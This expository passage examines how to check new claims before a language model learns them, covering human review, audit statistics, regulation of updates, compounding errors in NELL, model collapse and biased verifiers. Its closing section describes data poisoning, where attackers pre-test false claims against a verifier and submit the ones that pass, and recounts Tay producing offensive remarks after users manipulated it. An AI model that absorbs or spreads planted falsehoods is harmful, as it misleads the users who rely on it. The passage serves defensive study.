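Many of the claims a model encounters can't be settled by any of these checks. Historical events can't be rerun, and although a laboratory can expose some forged letters by dating the paper, a genuine letter can still contain a lie. A person's account of their own reasons is even harder to test. Records could confirm that a user moved to Boston and started a new job there, but only the user could say whether the job was the reason.

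Experiments also can't settle definitions. The dispute over A-Lab was partly about whether a disordered version of a compound counts as the same material, and whether a product that is just over half target compound counts as a success. Chemists can agree on conventions for both, and a verifier can apply them, but no measurement can show that the conventions are correct.

Some events happen once and can be checked only through reports. PayPal's board made Enrique Lores chief executive, and the evidence is the announcement and the filings. Someone could have turned the claim into a forecast before 1 March, but the forecast would have been checked against the same announcement.

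The claim that the bakery on Mill Street closes on Mondays is easier to check. Anyone who buys a loaf there on an ordinary Monday has refuted it. A locked door would be weaker evidence in its favor, since the baker might be ill. But if the claim is that the bakery ran out of rye bread at ten o'clock last Tuesday, there is probably nothing left to measure, and a verifier would have to rely on the people who were there.

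## What human review can and cannot catch

A customer who found the bakery out of rye bread last Tuesday has first-hand knowledge that no document or experiment can supply. The reviewers a developer hires to check claims seldom have such knowledge. They mostly read the same pages as an automatic judge, but more slowly. The errors they can catch depend on what the developer asks them to decide, which claims they see and how many they receive in a day.

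### Three different jobs

The reviewer's first job is to judge a claim. They look for evidence that the bakery closes on Mondays, then accept the claim, reject it or leave it open.

Judging a source takes less work per claim than judging each claim separately, because one decision covers everything the source publishes. Someone has to judge sources before a system like Metales and Grabenheinrich's can let trusted ones overrule its other checks. But a mistaken decision also affects many claims. If a reviewer approves a site that supplies 2,000 claims a year and 3% of them are false, that decision admits 60 falsehoods a year. Rejecting a source holds back its true claims along with the false ones, as in Raja's test of graded narrators.

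The third job is approving a whole update. After the model has trained on a batch of claims, a person reads the test results and decides whether to release the new version. This review can catch a model that has forgotten old facts or become worse at writing code, but like Metales and Grabenheinrich's regression test, it will rarely catch a false claim in the batch. It also gives the developer a last chance to undo the whole update, which is easy if the new knowledge is stored in a removable adapter.

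### When the reviewer already knows the answer

People are best at checking facts about their own lives. *Transfiver* (Park, Yoon and Lim, 2026) starts with an assistant that has helped someone for months and has stored outdated information, such as the old time of a meeting. Other researchers train the model to notice such changes, but Park and colleagues would leave that judgment to the user, who knows that the meeting moved.

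In this design, the assistant keeps all its stored information about a user in one set of entries, and the model's weights stay fixed. The model revises the entries during the conversation, and the user can retire, restore or rewrite any of them. The entries the user sees must be the only record the model uses, so that no hidden copy can bring back an old value.

The test used 44 cases from a public collection of long conversations. In each case, a user states something and later replaces it. Three small open models answered questions after the old entry was either left out of a single prompt or permanently retired.

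| | Old entry left out of one prompt | Old entry retired |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on that turn | 66–70% | 66–70% |
| Old entry back on the next turn | 31 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Correct on the next turn | 43–52% | 66–70% |
| Earlier value recovered when asked for | 0 of 44 | 14–17 of 44 |

The second row follows almost directly from the design, because an entry still in the store can always be retrieved. The third row is more useful because it shows that a stale entry lowered accuracy by 18 to 23 percentage points. Even without the stale entry, the models got about a third of the questions wrong.

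No real users took part in the experiment, as Park says in *Interview with Minji Park* (Smith, 2026), and she adds that people make mistakes too. The experiment therefore shows how much a correct human edit helps, but the researchers did not measure how long corrections take or how often users would bother to make them.

The approach also doesn't extend easily to facts that many users share. A user is the authority on their own meetings but not on who runs PayPal, and letting users rewrite shared facts would let attackers insert false ones. The people who corrected NELL, an earlier program that learned continually from the web, had to judge claims about the world at large, as most reviewers do.

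### Which claims to send

Having people review only the claims the verifier is unsure about works only if its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The fact-checking system EAVer was least accurate on claims it was moderately sure of, so reviewers who saw only the unsure ones would have missed that group, as well as all the confident mistakes.

Consequences matter as well. If $p$ is the estimated probability that a claim is false, $L$ the harm of learning it in that case and $t$ the minutes needed to check it, a reasonable way to order the queue is by

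$$\frac{pL}{t}.$$

Suppose a claim about a drug dose has a 2% chance of being wrong, would do 1,000 units of harm if it were, and takes 20 minutes to check. It scores 1 (0.02 × 1,000 ÷ 20). A claim about a bakery's closing day, with a 40% chance of being wrong, 1 unit of harm and a five-minute check, scores 0.08 (0.4 × 1 ÷ 5). Reviewers therefore check the dose first, even though the verifier rates it 98% likely to be correct.

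Both methods look for errors where somebody expects them. If reviewers find 40 falsehoods among the 500 most suspicious of a day's 10,000 claims, they can't use that count to estimate how many are in the other 9,500, because the 500 were chosen for being unusual. To estimate the errors nobody suspected, the developer has to check some claims at random, including ones that look safe. If auditors check a random 2% of the accepted claims and find three falsehoods, the best estimate is 150 in total, because each claim checked represents 50.

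Three is a small number to build on, so the estimate is rough. When auditors check $n$ claims and find a share $\hat p$ false, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

If an audit of 400 claims finds 12 falsehoods, the estimated rate is 3%, give or take 1.7 points. The formula doesn't work if the audit finds none, but the true rate is then probably below $3/n$ for an audit of $n$ claims, or 1% for an audit of 300. Auditing rejected claims in the same way gives an estimate of how many true claims the verifier is rejecting.

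Random audits are a poor way to find rare but dangerous errors. If one accepted claim in 10,000 is a dangerous falsehood, an audit of 300 claims has a 97% chance of finding none. A developer worried about drug doses still has to send every claim about them to review.

### How often reviewers are wrong

Wei and colleagues compared their automatic checker, SAFE, with human annotators on about 16,000 claims from biographies. The two agreed on 72% of the claims. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. The annotators had worked from Wikipedia while SAFE searched the web, so some of their "errors" were probably correct readings of a page that left something out. Even so, human verdicts made under ordinary working conditions can't be treated as ground truth.

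Even a fairly good auditor can give a misleading picture when errors are rare. Imagine one who flags 80% of false claims and, by mistake, 3% of true ones. In 1,000 accepted claims of which 20 are false, this auditor flags 16 falsehoods and about 29 truths. The audit reports an error rate of 4.5% when the real one is 2%. The developer can correct for this with

$$p = \frac{q-b}{s-b},$$

where $q$ is the share of claims flagged, $s$ the share of false claims the auditor flags and $b$ the share of true ones. Measuring $s$ and $b$ means slipping in some claims whose answers are already known.

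Reviewers also miss things that would take a minute to check. ChatAI, a news site, describes a study in *The Lancet* that searched 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to work that does not exist. One paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Many of those papers had presumably been through peer review, and a reviewer who looked up every reference would have caught most of the fabrications. The figures do not measure how often reviewers miss fabrications, because nobody counted the ones they stopped.

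Seeing a machine's verdict can make a human reviewer less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%. The size of the effect may well differ for checking news, but an auditor who first reads that the verifier accepted a claim is more likely to accept it too, so the audit misses errors it is meant to count. A simple precaution is to hide the verifier's verdict until the auditor has recorded their own.

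### Expert answers that turned out to be wrong

Experts with plenty of time also make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, with solutions, collected from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers had the answers put into numerical form so that a program could compare them without relying on a judge's opinion.

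OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to get several of the problems wrong. The researchers went back to the experts and found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers to these problems were all right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. A later automated check found two more problems whose wording did not specify a convention, so more than one answer was defensible.

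On a 50-problem test, each wrong reference answer lowers the score of a model that solved the problem correctly by two percentage points. A verifier trained on these wrong answers would learn to reject correct ones.

The experts rechecked their work because a strong model disagreed with it. If a model and an expert make the same mistake, no disagreement prompts a recheck. Chandra and colleagues mention that some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. These mistakes could be found only by rechecking some of the problems on which everybody agreed. Each recheck could take an expert up to a day, so few projects would pay for many.

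### How much a team can check

Suppose 10,000 claims arrive each day and a reviewer spends six hours a day on them. The number of reviewers needed depends on the share of claims sent to review and the time each one takes:

| Share sent to review | 1 minute each | 5 minutes each | 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 8 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 7 | 42 |
| 20% | 6 | 28 | 167 |
| 100% | 28 | 139 | 833 |

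If 30% of the claims are false, the verifier from the first section's worked example accepts 4,200 true claims and 150 false ones each day, and rejects 2,800 true claims and 2,850 false ones. Ten reviewers who spend five minutes on each claim can check 720 a day. The developer uses 120 of those checks to audit a random sample of accepted claims, which should contain about four false ones. The other 600 checks go to rejected claims, to recover some of the true ones.

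If the reviewers accept 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, they approve 268 true claims and 30 false ones. About 10% of what they approve is false, compared with 3.4% of what the machine approved, because half of the claims they review are false. Ignoring the few claims the audit removes, the false share of what the model learns rises slightly, to 3.9%, while the model gains less than a tenth of the true claims it was missing. That tradeoff might be worthwhile for important claims, but not for a random selection.

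Reviewers could instead spend the same 50 hours judging 50 sources, at an hour each. If all 50 were approved and each confirmed 20 of the missing truths a day, the model would gain 1,000 truths a day with no further review. Any mistake in judging a source would also have effects every day, which is a good reason to spend part of the audit on claims from approved sources.

These sums assume that the number of claims stays steady. If a team can check 720 claims a day and 600 need checking, it keeps up. If the number needing checks doubles to 1,200, the team falls behind by 480 a day, and after a month it has twenty days of work waiting. Something like this has happened at arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and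 almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Its volunteer moderators check whether a paper meets arXiv's scholarly standards, which takes much less work than finding out whether its results are true.

Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each author to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Gault (2026) quotes a statement by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, that a fairly small share of authors send in large numbers of poor papers and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. In May, arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors who plainly did not check what a language model wrote. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed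 the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

A model's developer could cap how many claims each source may contribute in a day. This would protect the reviewers' time, but it would treat careful and careless newspapers alike, and anyone with several websites could get around it.

### Letting models argue in front of the reviewer

Reviewers spend some of their five minutes finding the relevant evidence, which a model can do for them. But the model may find evidence for only one side. One way to address this is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Each debater can help its case by exposing the other's mistakes.

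*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could read them, and a program marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. Human judges picked the right one of two answers 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Language model judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, which is reassuring because it might have helped the debater defending the wrong answer just as much.

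Other tasks gave less encouraging results. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as judges throughout. Debate worked better than a single adviser arguing for an answer that might be wrong. But it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When both had the same information, the results were mixed. The models in both experiments are old, and stronger debaters could be better at finding evidence or at hiding it.

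For new claims, a document that settles the matter plays the role of the story in Khan and colleagues' experiment. In a debate about who runs PayPal, one side would quote an article naming Alex Chriss and the other the announcement about Enrique Lores. A reviewer who sees the dates of both can decide in seconds. In a debate about the bakery's Mondays, the two sides would probably bring up one unreliable web page and general remarks about bakers, and the reviewer should leave the claim open however well either side argued.

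### Rules for systems that change after release

Regulators used to approve products that stayed the same, so they have had to deal with the third job, approving updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) points out that other changes may still need one.

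The final guidance dates from August 2025. An international forum of regulators has since agreed on principles for similar plans elsewhere, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The FDA is still gathering views on devices built on generative AI, which includes language models. In a discussion paper published in August 2026, it asks, among other things, how to monitor such devices after release (FDA (2026)).

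This kind of plan suits a maker who intends to retrain a scan-reading model on images from a new type of scanner and can say in advance how accurate the model must be. It is much less suited to a model that learns from the news, because nobody can list next month's facts. The maker could only describe how it will check them, and the regulator would have to judge whether those checks are good enough.

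Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Developers must also take suitable measures against any that remain. For example, a system might rank job applicants and then learn from who was hired. If it wrongly ranks graduates of one college low, employers hire fewer of them, and training on the hiring record reinforces the error.

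This duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cobalt, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a system in the first group that is on the market before the deadline is exempt unless its maker substantially modifies it afterwards.

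Whether continual learning counts as a substantial modification therefore matters a good deal. Under the 2024 text, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count. This exception resembles the FDA's plans. Article 15 is also narrower than the problem of false claims, because it deals only with errors that a high-risk system feeds back to itself. It does not cover a falsehood from an outside website, or a general chatbot that learns the wrong closing day for a bakery, since such a chatbot is not a high-risk system.

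## How unchecked errors compound

The feedback loops in Article 15 run through the outside world, from a system's outputs to its later inputs. A shorter loop runs inside any model that checks new claims against what it has already learned. If the model learns one false claim, that claim can help others get past the check. The argument that errors compound in this way has three premises:

1. An accepted error becomes a standard for judging later claims.
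2. It makes related errors more likely to pass.
3. Nothing outside the loop removes it.

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that the bakery on Mill Street is closed on Mondays. Later, one page falsely reports that the owner rents out the empty shop on Mondays, and another correctly announces a Monday discount on rye bread. If the model checks new claims against its existing beliefs, the first page fits and the second doesn't. The original error therefore leads the model to accept another false claim and reject a true one that might have corrected it.

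A simple count shows how much this could matter. Suppose each accepted error leads on average to $r$ more errors that the verifier would otherwise have rejected. Those lead to $r^2$ more, and so on, so for $r$ below 1 the expected total, including the first error, is

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}.$$

The total is 2 at $r = 0.5$ and 10 at $r = 0.9$, and it grows without limit at $r = 1$ or above. The verifier in the first section's worked example let in 15 falsehoods per 1,000 claims, which would grow to 30 at $r = 0.5$ and 150 at $r = 0.9$.

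Correcting only some of the errors can stop the growth. If somebody removes a share $q$ of the errors before they lead to others, $r$ falls to $r(1-q)$. At $r = 1.2$, the total has no limit. Removing a quarter of the errors lowers $r$ to 0.9, for a total of 10, and removing half lowers it to 0.6, for a total of 2.5. Errors that are removed only after they have led to others don't count towards $q$.

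In practice $r$ would vary a lot. Few other claims depend on a bakery's closing day, but a false belief that some website is reliable could lead the model to accept thousands of false claims. Related claims also run out eventually, so the number of errors can't grow forever, even with $r$ above 1.

The first premise is false if the verifier doesn't learn from the stream. A proof checker doesn't, and neither does a prior-conflict check that uses the model's original weights, as Metales and Grabenheinrich's did. But a fixed standard goes out of date and blocks legitimate updates. The premise holds for a model that checks new facts against its current beliefs or its own saved notes. It can also hold for a web search, if sites have copied the model's earlier mistakes.

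### A program that read the web for eight years

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, was a program at Carnegie Mellon University that collected facts from web pages around the clock. According to *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, 2019), it ran from January 2010 to September 2018 and ended with about 120 million beliefs, held with varying confidence. Unlike a language model, NELL stored its beliefs as short entries that put something in a category, such as cities or birds, or recorded a relation between two things, such as a team and its sport.

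The first version, which Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) describe in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, started with 123 categories and 55 relations, and 10 to 15 examples of each. Four components proposed new entries:

- A pattern learner found phrases that often surrounded known examples, such as "mayor of X" for cities, and then looked for other words in the same phrases.
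- A list reader searched for web pages that listed several known examples and took the other items on the list.
- A classifier looked at the form of a name. It learned, for instance, that a name ending in "peak" is probably a mountain.
- A rule learner inferred new facts from old ones, such as that an athlete in the NBA plays basketball. People approved or rejected its rules, which took a few minutes.

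NELL promoted a proposal to a belief if one component gave it a probability above 90%, or if several components proposed it with lower probabilities. The pattern learner calculated its probability as $1 - 0.5^c$, where $c$ was the number of accepted patterns that had found the entry, so four patterns were enough on their own. After each iteration, the components retrained on the larger set of beliefs. This version of NELL never demoted a belief, so all three premises held.

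The researchers knew that such a system could drift. In their talk *Never Ending Learning*, Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) gave the example of a program that starts with Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle and Cupertino as its cities. It learns the pattern "live in X", which matches San Francisco but also "denial". From "denial" it learns "traits such as X", and soon it lists anxiety and selfishness as cities.

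NELL's main protection against errors was to link its categories. The researchers specified which categories were mutually exclusive, so NELL could not accept something as a city if it had already accepted it as an emotion. For a relation such as "team plays sport", the first item had to be at least a candidate team and the second a candidate sport. In a ten-iteration test on 44 categories, 90% of the accepted entries were correct when the pattern learner and list reader worked together under such constraints. When they worked separately without constraints, 41% of the pattern learner's entries and 59% of the list reader's were correct.

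The links slowed the drift but did not stop it. Carlson and colleagues had people judge 100 beliefs from each third of NELL's first 66 iterations, which ran over 67 days. Precision is the share of promoted beliefs that were correct, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Iterations | Beliefs promoted | Estimated precision | Implied false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 8,900 |
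| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 32,700 |

With samples of 100, the last two precision figures could each be off by nine or ten points, but the decline is too large to be chance. NELL promoted slightly fewer beliefs in each successive period but made nearly four times as many mistakes in the third as in the first. Over the whole run, precision was 74%. The judges also counted facts that had once been true, such as a team's former coach, as correct. By that standard, it would be correct to name Alex Chriss, PayPal's former chief executive, as its current one.

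### Why precision fell

NELL had correctly learned that cookies are baked goods. From that belief, its pattern learner picked up the phrase "X are enabled in", which web pages use about the small files that browsers store, and proposed "persistent cookies" as a baked good. The name classifier had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" tend to be baked goods, so it also classified the phrase as one, and NELL promoted the entry. Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL* describes a domino effect of further mistakes in the category after NELL had put "internet cookies" there.

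A true claim about a word with two meanings was therefore enough to start the loop. The designers had chosen components that they expected to make different mistakes, but these two agreed because both had learned from the same belief. Their agreement was little better evidence than a single report repeated.

By iteration 100, NELL had collected 2,636 supposed emotions using 490 patterns. The earliest entries were words such as shame, guilt and regret, which it found with patterns like "heart filled with". The most recent entries included "policy relevance" and "full support", and one of the latest patterns was "browser with JavaScript".

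Compounding explains only part of the decline. Carlson and colleagues point out that NELL learned the easiest facts first, so its components would have had to improve to keep the same precision. Some web pages were also bad sources. For card games, precision in small samples fell from 40% to 20% to zero over the three periods, largely because casino spam produced entries such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". NELL promoted 2,472 card games in the last period, more than four times as many as in either earlier period, so this category probably supplied about 7% of the last period's errors. But precision stayed above 90% in all three periods for half of the 14 categories and relations that the researchers examined separately. So $r$ was probably close to zero for scientists and record labels and well above zero for a few low-precision categories.

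### What brief human correction did

From iteration 100, people checked NELL's beliefs every ten iterations, spending five minutes on each category or relation. With 182 categories and relations at the time, a complete check would take about 15 hours. About three quarters needed little or no correction, but 45 needed a lot. The quickest remedy was to delete every belief a category had gained since the iteration when it went wrong, which must have removed some true beliefs too. People also labelled some wrong entries so that NELL's components could learn from them.

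Mitchell and colleagues estimated that the precision of the whole collection started at 90% and fell as low as 71%. By October 2010 their estimate was back up to 87%, a figure also reported in the New York Times' *Aiming to Learn as We Do, a Machine Teaches Itself* (2010). Deleting wrong entries raises precision even if NELL reads no better, so the recovery doesn't by itself show that its reading had improved.

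Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (*Never-Ending Learning*, 2015) later rebuilt NELL as it had been at ten points in its history and had each version read the same web pages. They then judged each version's most confident predictions, leaving out any on which people had given feedback. The version from iteration 166 was more precise than those from iterations 261 to 731. The researchers think corrections had temporarily improved what NELL learned next, because 31% of all the feedback it had received by late 2014 came between iterations 100 and 166. The benefit apparently faded when corrections became less frequent.

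Precision then rose again, to 85% for the ten most confident new predictions in each of 31 categories and relations. By then NELL had more components and could remove old beliefs, and people had flagged about 85,000 of its mistakes over its first 58 months. This is good evidence that errors don't always compound. But some errors persisted for years. NELL treated phrases ending in "layer" as usually naming positions in a sports team, so it accepted "cloud layer" as one. Mitchell and colleagues explain that a program working alone can at best find out whether its beliefs are consistent, not whether they are correct.

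### Model collapse

Later research on compounding errors has mostly studied models that learn from text or images generated by earlier models. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that repeated training on such output, unfiltered, makes models drift from the original data and lose variety, which researchers call model collapse. The worst results occur only when the original data is thrown away, so predictions based on this finding that language models would decline as their own writing filled the web now look too pessimistic.

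Suppose a model estimates the average weight of the bakery's rye loaves from 100 real loaves, with an error variance of $v$. It then generates 100 loaf weights around its estimate, the next model estimates the average from those, and so on. If each model uses only the newest sample, every sample adds its own random error, and the variance after ten samples is $10v$. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) proves the same steady growth for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data.

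Now suppose each model keeps all the earlier samples. The tenth sample is only a tenth of the data, so its random error moves the estimate by only a tenth as much and adds only $v/100$ to the variance. The total is

$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v,$$

however long the process runs. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves that the error in linear regression also stays below a fixed limit when data accumulate. The constant in the formula gives *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) its title. Generating more and more synthetic data without keeping the real data only slows the growth, because the error then rises with the logarithm of the number of generations.

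*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) likewise proves that collapse is inevitable if each generation replaces all the real data, but finds that it is no longer inevitable if even 1% of the real data is kept. Synthetic data can still do harm when the error is limited. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that if a fixed share $p$ of the training data is synthetic and of low quality, the error of a linear model cannot fall below a floor proportional to $p^2$, no matter how much data there is. Cutting the share from 10% to 1% lowers that floor a hundredfold.

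Keeping old data is therefore a good way to protect what a model already knows, but it does much less to keep out new false claims. "Real" data in this research means data that didn't come from a model, and a web page written by a person can still give the wrong closing day. For last week's events, no old data exist. The theory of accumulating data also covers random errors, which tend to cancel out, whereas a verifier that keeps making the same mistake pushes the model in one direction.

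### Retraining with an imperfect verifier

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a verifier filters the synthetic data in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In their model, the truth is a list of numbers $\theta^\star$ that determines the output $y$ for an input $x$, apart from random noise. The learner uses real data only to make its first estimate. It then repeatedly generates data from its current estimate, discards whatever the verifier rejects, and makes a new estimate from the rest.

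The verifier has its own idea of the truth, $\theta_c$, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge centre. It answers yes to a data point if

$$|y - x^\top \theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c,$$

and no otherwise. Here $r$ is a tolerance (unrelated to the $r$ in the count of errors) and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$ is the verifier's bias. Yi and colleagues assume that the truth lies within the tolerance, so the verifier is only somewhat wrong.

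The loaves are the simplest case. Suppose their true average weight is 800 grams, with a standard deviation of 50, and the model's estimate starts out exactly right. The verifier accepts any weight between 750 and 950 grams. That range includes the true average and most real loaves, but its centre is 850. When the model generates weights around 800 grams, the verifier rejects about 16% as too light and almost none as too heavy. The accepted weights average 814 grams, which becomes the new estimate. The next round raises it to 823, and after ten rounds it is about 847, even though every weight the model learned from was plausible. These figures leave out sampling noise.

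A verifier that caught only one kind of mistake would do even worse. If it rejected loaves that were too light but accepted any heavy one, the estimate would rise without limit.

Filtering can help as well as harm. After one round, the expected squared error, measured in squared standard deviations and leaving out a small correction, is

$$\frac{m_2}{n_1} + \frac{m_2^2}{n_0} + m_1^2,$$

where $n_0$ is the number of real loaves and $n_1$ the number of accepted synthetic ones. The share of the variance that remains after filtering is $m_2$, which is always below 1, and $m_1$ is how far filtering shifts the average. With real loaves alone, the error would be $1/n_0$. A verifier thus reduces the variance at the price of some bias.

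Suppose the learner has 100 real loaves and 1,000 accepted synthetic ones. If the verifier's range is centred on the truth, from 700 to 900 grams, then $m_1$ is zero and $m_2$ is about 0.77. The squared error falls by about a third, from 0.0100 to 0.0068. If the range is instead 750 to 950 grams, the bias term alone is 0.08, eight times the error the learner started with. The first round does more harm than good if the range is off-centre by more than about 12 grams. With a hundred times as many loaves of both kinds, that margin shrinks to about 1 gram, so a good model needs a much more accurate verifier than a poor model does.

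Over many rounds, the verifier's influence takes over. Yi and colleagues prove that after $k$ rounds the estimate $\hat\theta^k$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta^k - \theta_c\rVert^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta^0 - \theta_c\rVert^2 + \text{sampling noise},$$

where $\rho$ is a number below 1. With $\rho = 0.8$ and no noise, ten rounds cut the squared distance to the verifier's centre to about 1% of what it was, since $0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$. If the number of accepted samples grows without limit, the noise disappears and the estimate reaches $\theta_c$. The truth, $\theta^\star$, doesn't appear in the formula.

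If the verifier is unbiased, it pulls the learner's estimate towards the truth, and the learner keeps improving. With a small bias, the learner may improve at first, then level off or get worse. With a large bias, it ends up worse than it started. A stricter tolerance moves the estimate faster but doesn't change where it ends up, so a biased verifier brings the learner to the wrong answer sooner when it is stricter. Without a verifier, the estimate drifts at random as noise accumulates.

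The theory covers numbers that a learner can estimate by averaging, which doesn't work for facts such as who runs PayPal. For such facts, the closest equivalent to a judge model's centre is presumably the answer it learned in training. If a judge trained before March 2026 filtered a model's answers about PayPal round after round, the model would probably settle on Alex Chriss. When the verifier is the majority vote of the model's own answers, the centre is whichever answer the model gave most often at the start.

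### Handwritten digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on two less artificial tasks. In the first, a small image generator learned to draw handwritten digits from only 500 real images. A second network, trained to tell real images from generated ones, served as the verifier. In each round, the verifier rated how realistic the generator's images were, and the generator trained on the top 10% for each digit.

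The researchers scored the images by how much their statistics differed from those of real ones, so lower scores are better. After 40 rounds the best generator scored 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, the images degraded badly. But the strongest verifier had been trained on all 60,000 images, so it gave the generator information from real data that the generator had never seen. Verifiers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains, and with the weak ones the generator levelled off early or got worse, which fits the theory. Even with the strongest verifier, improvement eventually stopped, partly because the verifier tended to reject the kinds of digits that were hardest for the generator to draw.

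In the second task, SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million weights, summarised news articles. After some training on real summaries, the model summarised the articles in the training set, and the researchers kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. They retrained the model on these and repeated the process for 15 rounds. Its scores on separate articles rose at first and then levelled off. Without filtering, the scores fluctuated around the starting value and did not collapse within 15 rounds.

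The verifier in this task could compare outputs with human-written summaries, which served as an answer key. The experiment shows that a language model can learn from its own filtered output, but it doesn't test what happens when the filter is wrong. New facts have no answer key, so the experiment with weak image verifiers is more relevant to them.

### When the verifier knows the truth

In October 2026, Sheen and Zhou's *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* studied a verifier with no bias. The verifier has the true answer to every question and accepts any generated answer within a distance $\delta$ of the truth. Like Yi and colleagues' verifier, its only output is accept or reject. Sheen and Zhou varied the tolerance $\delta$ and the randomness of the generated data, both of which Yi and colleagues kept fixed.

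When the model retrains all its weights and $\delta$ is small enough compared with the randomness of its answers, the initial error shrinks by a constant factor each round, and this time the model moves towards the truth. If $\delta$ is too large, the error can't fall quickly. The answers also need some variety, because if a model gives nearly the same answer every time, a strict verifier accepts mostly answers to questions the model already gets right, and the model learns little from them.

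Even with a perfect verifier, stricter isn't always better. Sheen and Zhou also considered a model that retrains only $s$ of its $d$ weights and leaves the others fixed, a simplified version of what many developers do to save computation. When the answers are random enough and $\delta$ is fairly small, the part of the error that comes from this randomness is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{s\,\tilde\sigma}{m}\left(\delta + \frac{d-s}{n\,\delta}\right),$$

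where $n$ is the number of real data points, $m$ the number of generated answers and $\tilde\sigma$ their randomness. A smaller $\delta$ makes the accepted answers more accurate, which shrinks the first term. It also leaves fewer of them, while the errors in the fixed weights remain, and this makes the second term grow. The two terms balance when $\delta$ is about $\sqrt{(d-s)/n}$, and making the verifier any stricter increases this part of the error. If the model retrains all its weights, $d - s$ is zero and the second term disappears.

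The two analyses suggest different remedies for a verifier that makes mistakes. If the model has too little accepted data, a looser tolerance may help. If the verifier is biased, adjusting the tolerance won't change where repeated retraining leads. Only information from outside the loop can change that, such as a batch of real data or human input like the five minutes somebody spent on each of NELL's categories.

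## How outsiders can plant false facts

Errors can build up even when everyone is honest, but some people also supply false claims on purpose. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a young American with people on Twitter. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it and would record conversations to adapt its speech to each user. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay was repeating racially and politically charged remarks within hours, and it eventually produced its own. It had tweeted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft suspended the account, according to the encyclopedia article *Tay (chatbot)*.

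Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users. These accounts don't establish what Tay learned from those users, or whether one user's remarks affected its replies to others. A chatbot can repeat a user's words without learning anything, and it can reuse stored conversations without any change to its weights. The incident is good evidence that people will quickly attack a system that learns from them, but it does little to explain how a false fact gets into a model's weights.

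### Why average accuracy overstates protection

Unlike an honest source, an attacker looks for falsehoods that the verifier will miss. In the first section's worked example, 300 of 1,000 claims were false and the verifier accepted 15 of them. If an attacker tests false claims on the same verifier beforehand and adds 30 that passed, the verifier accepts 45 of 330 false claims, and the false share of what the model learns rises from 3.4% to 9.7%. The verifier still accepts 5% of the false claims in the developer's own test set.

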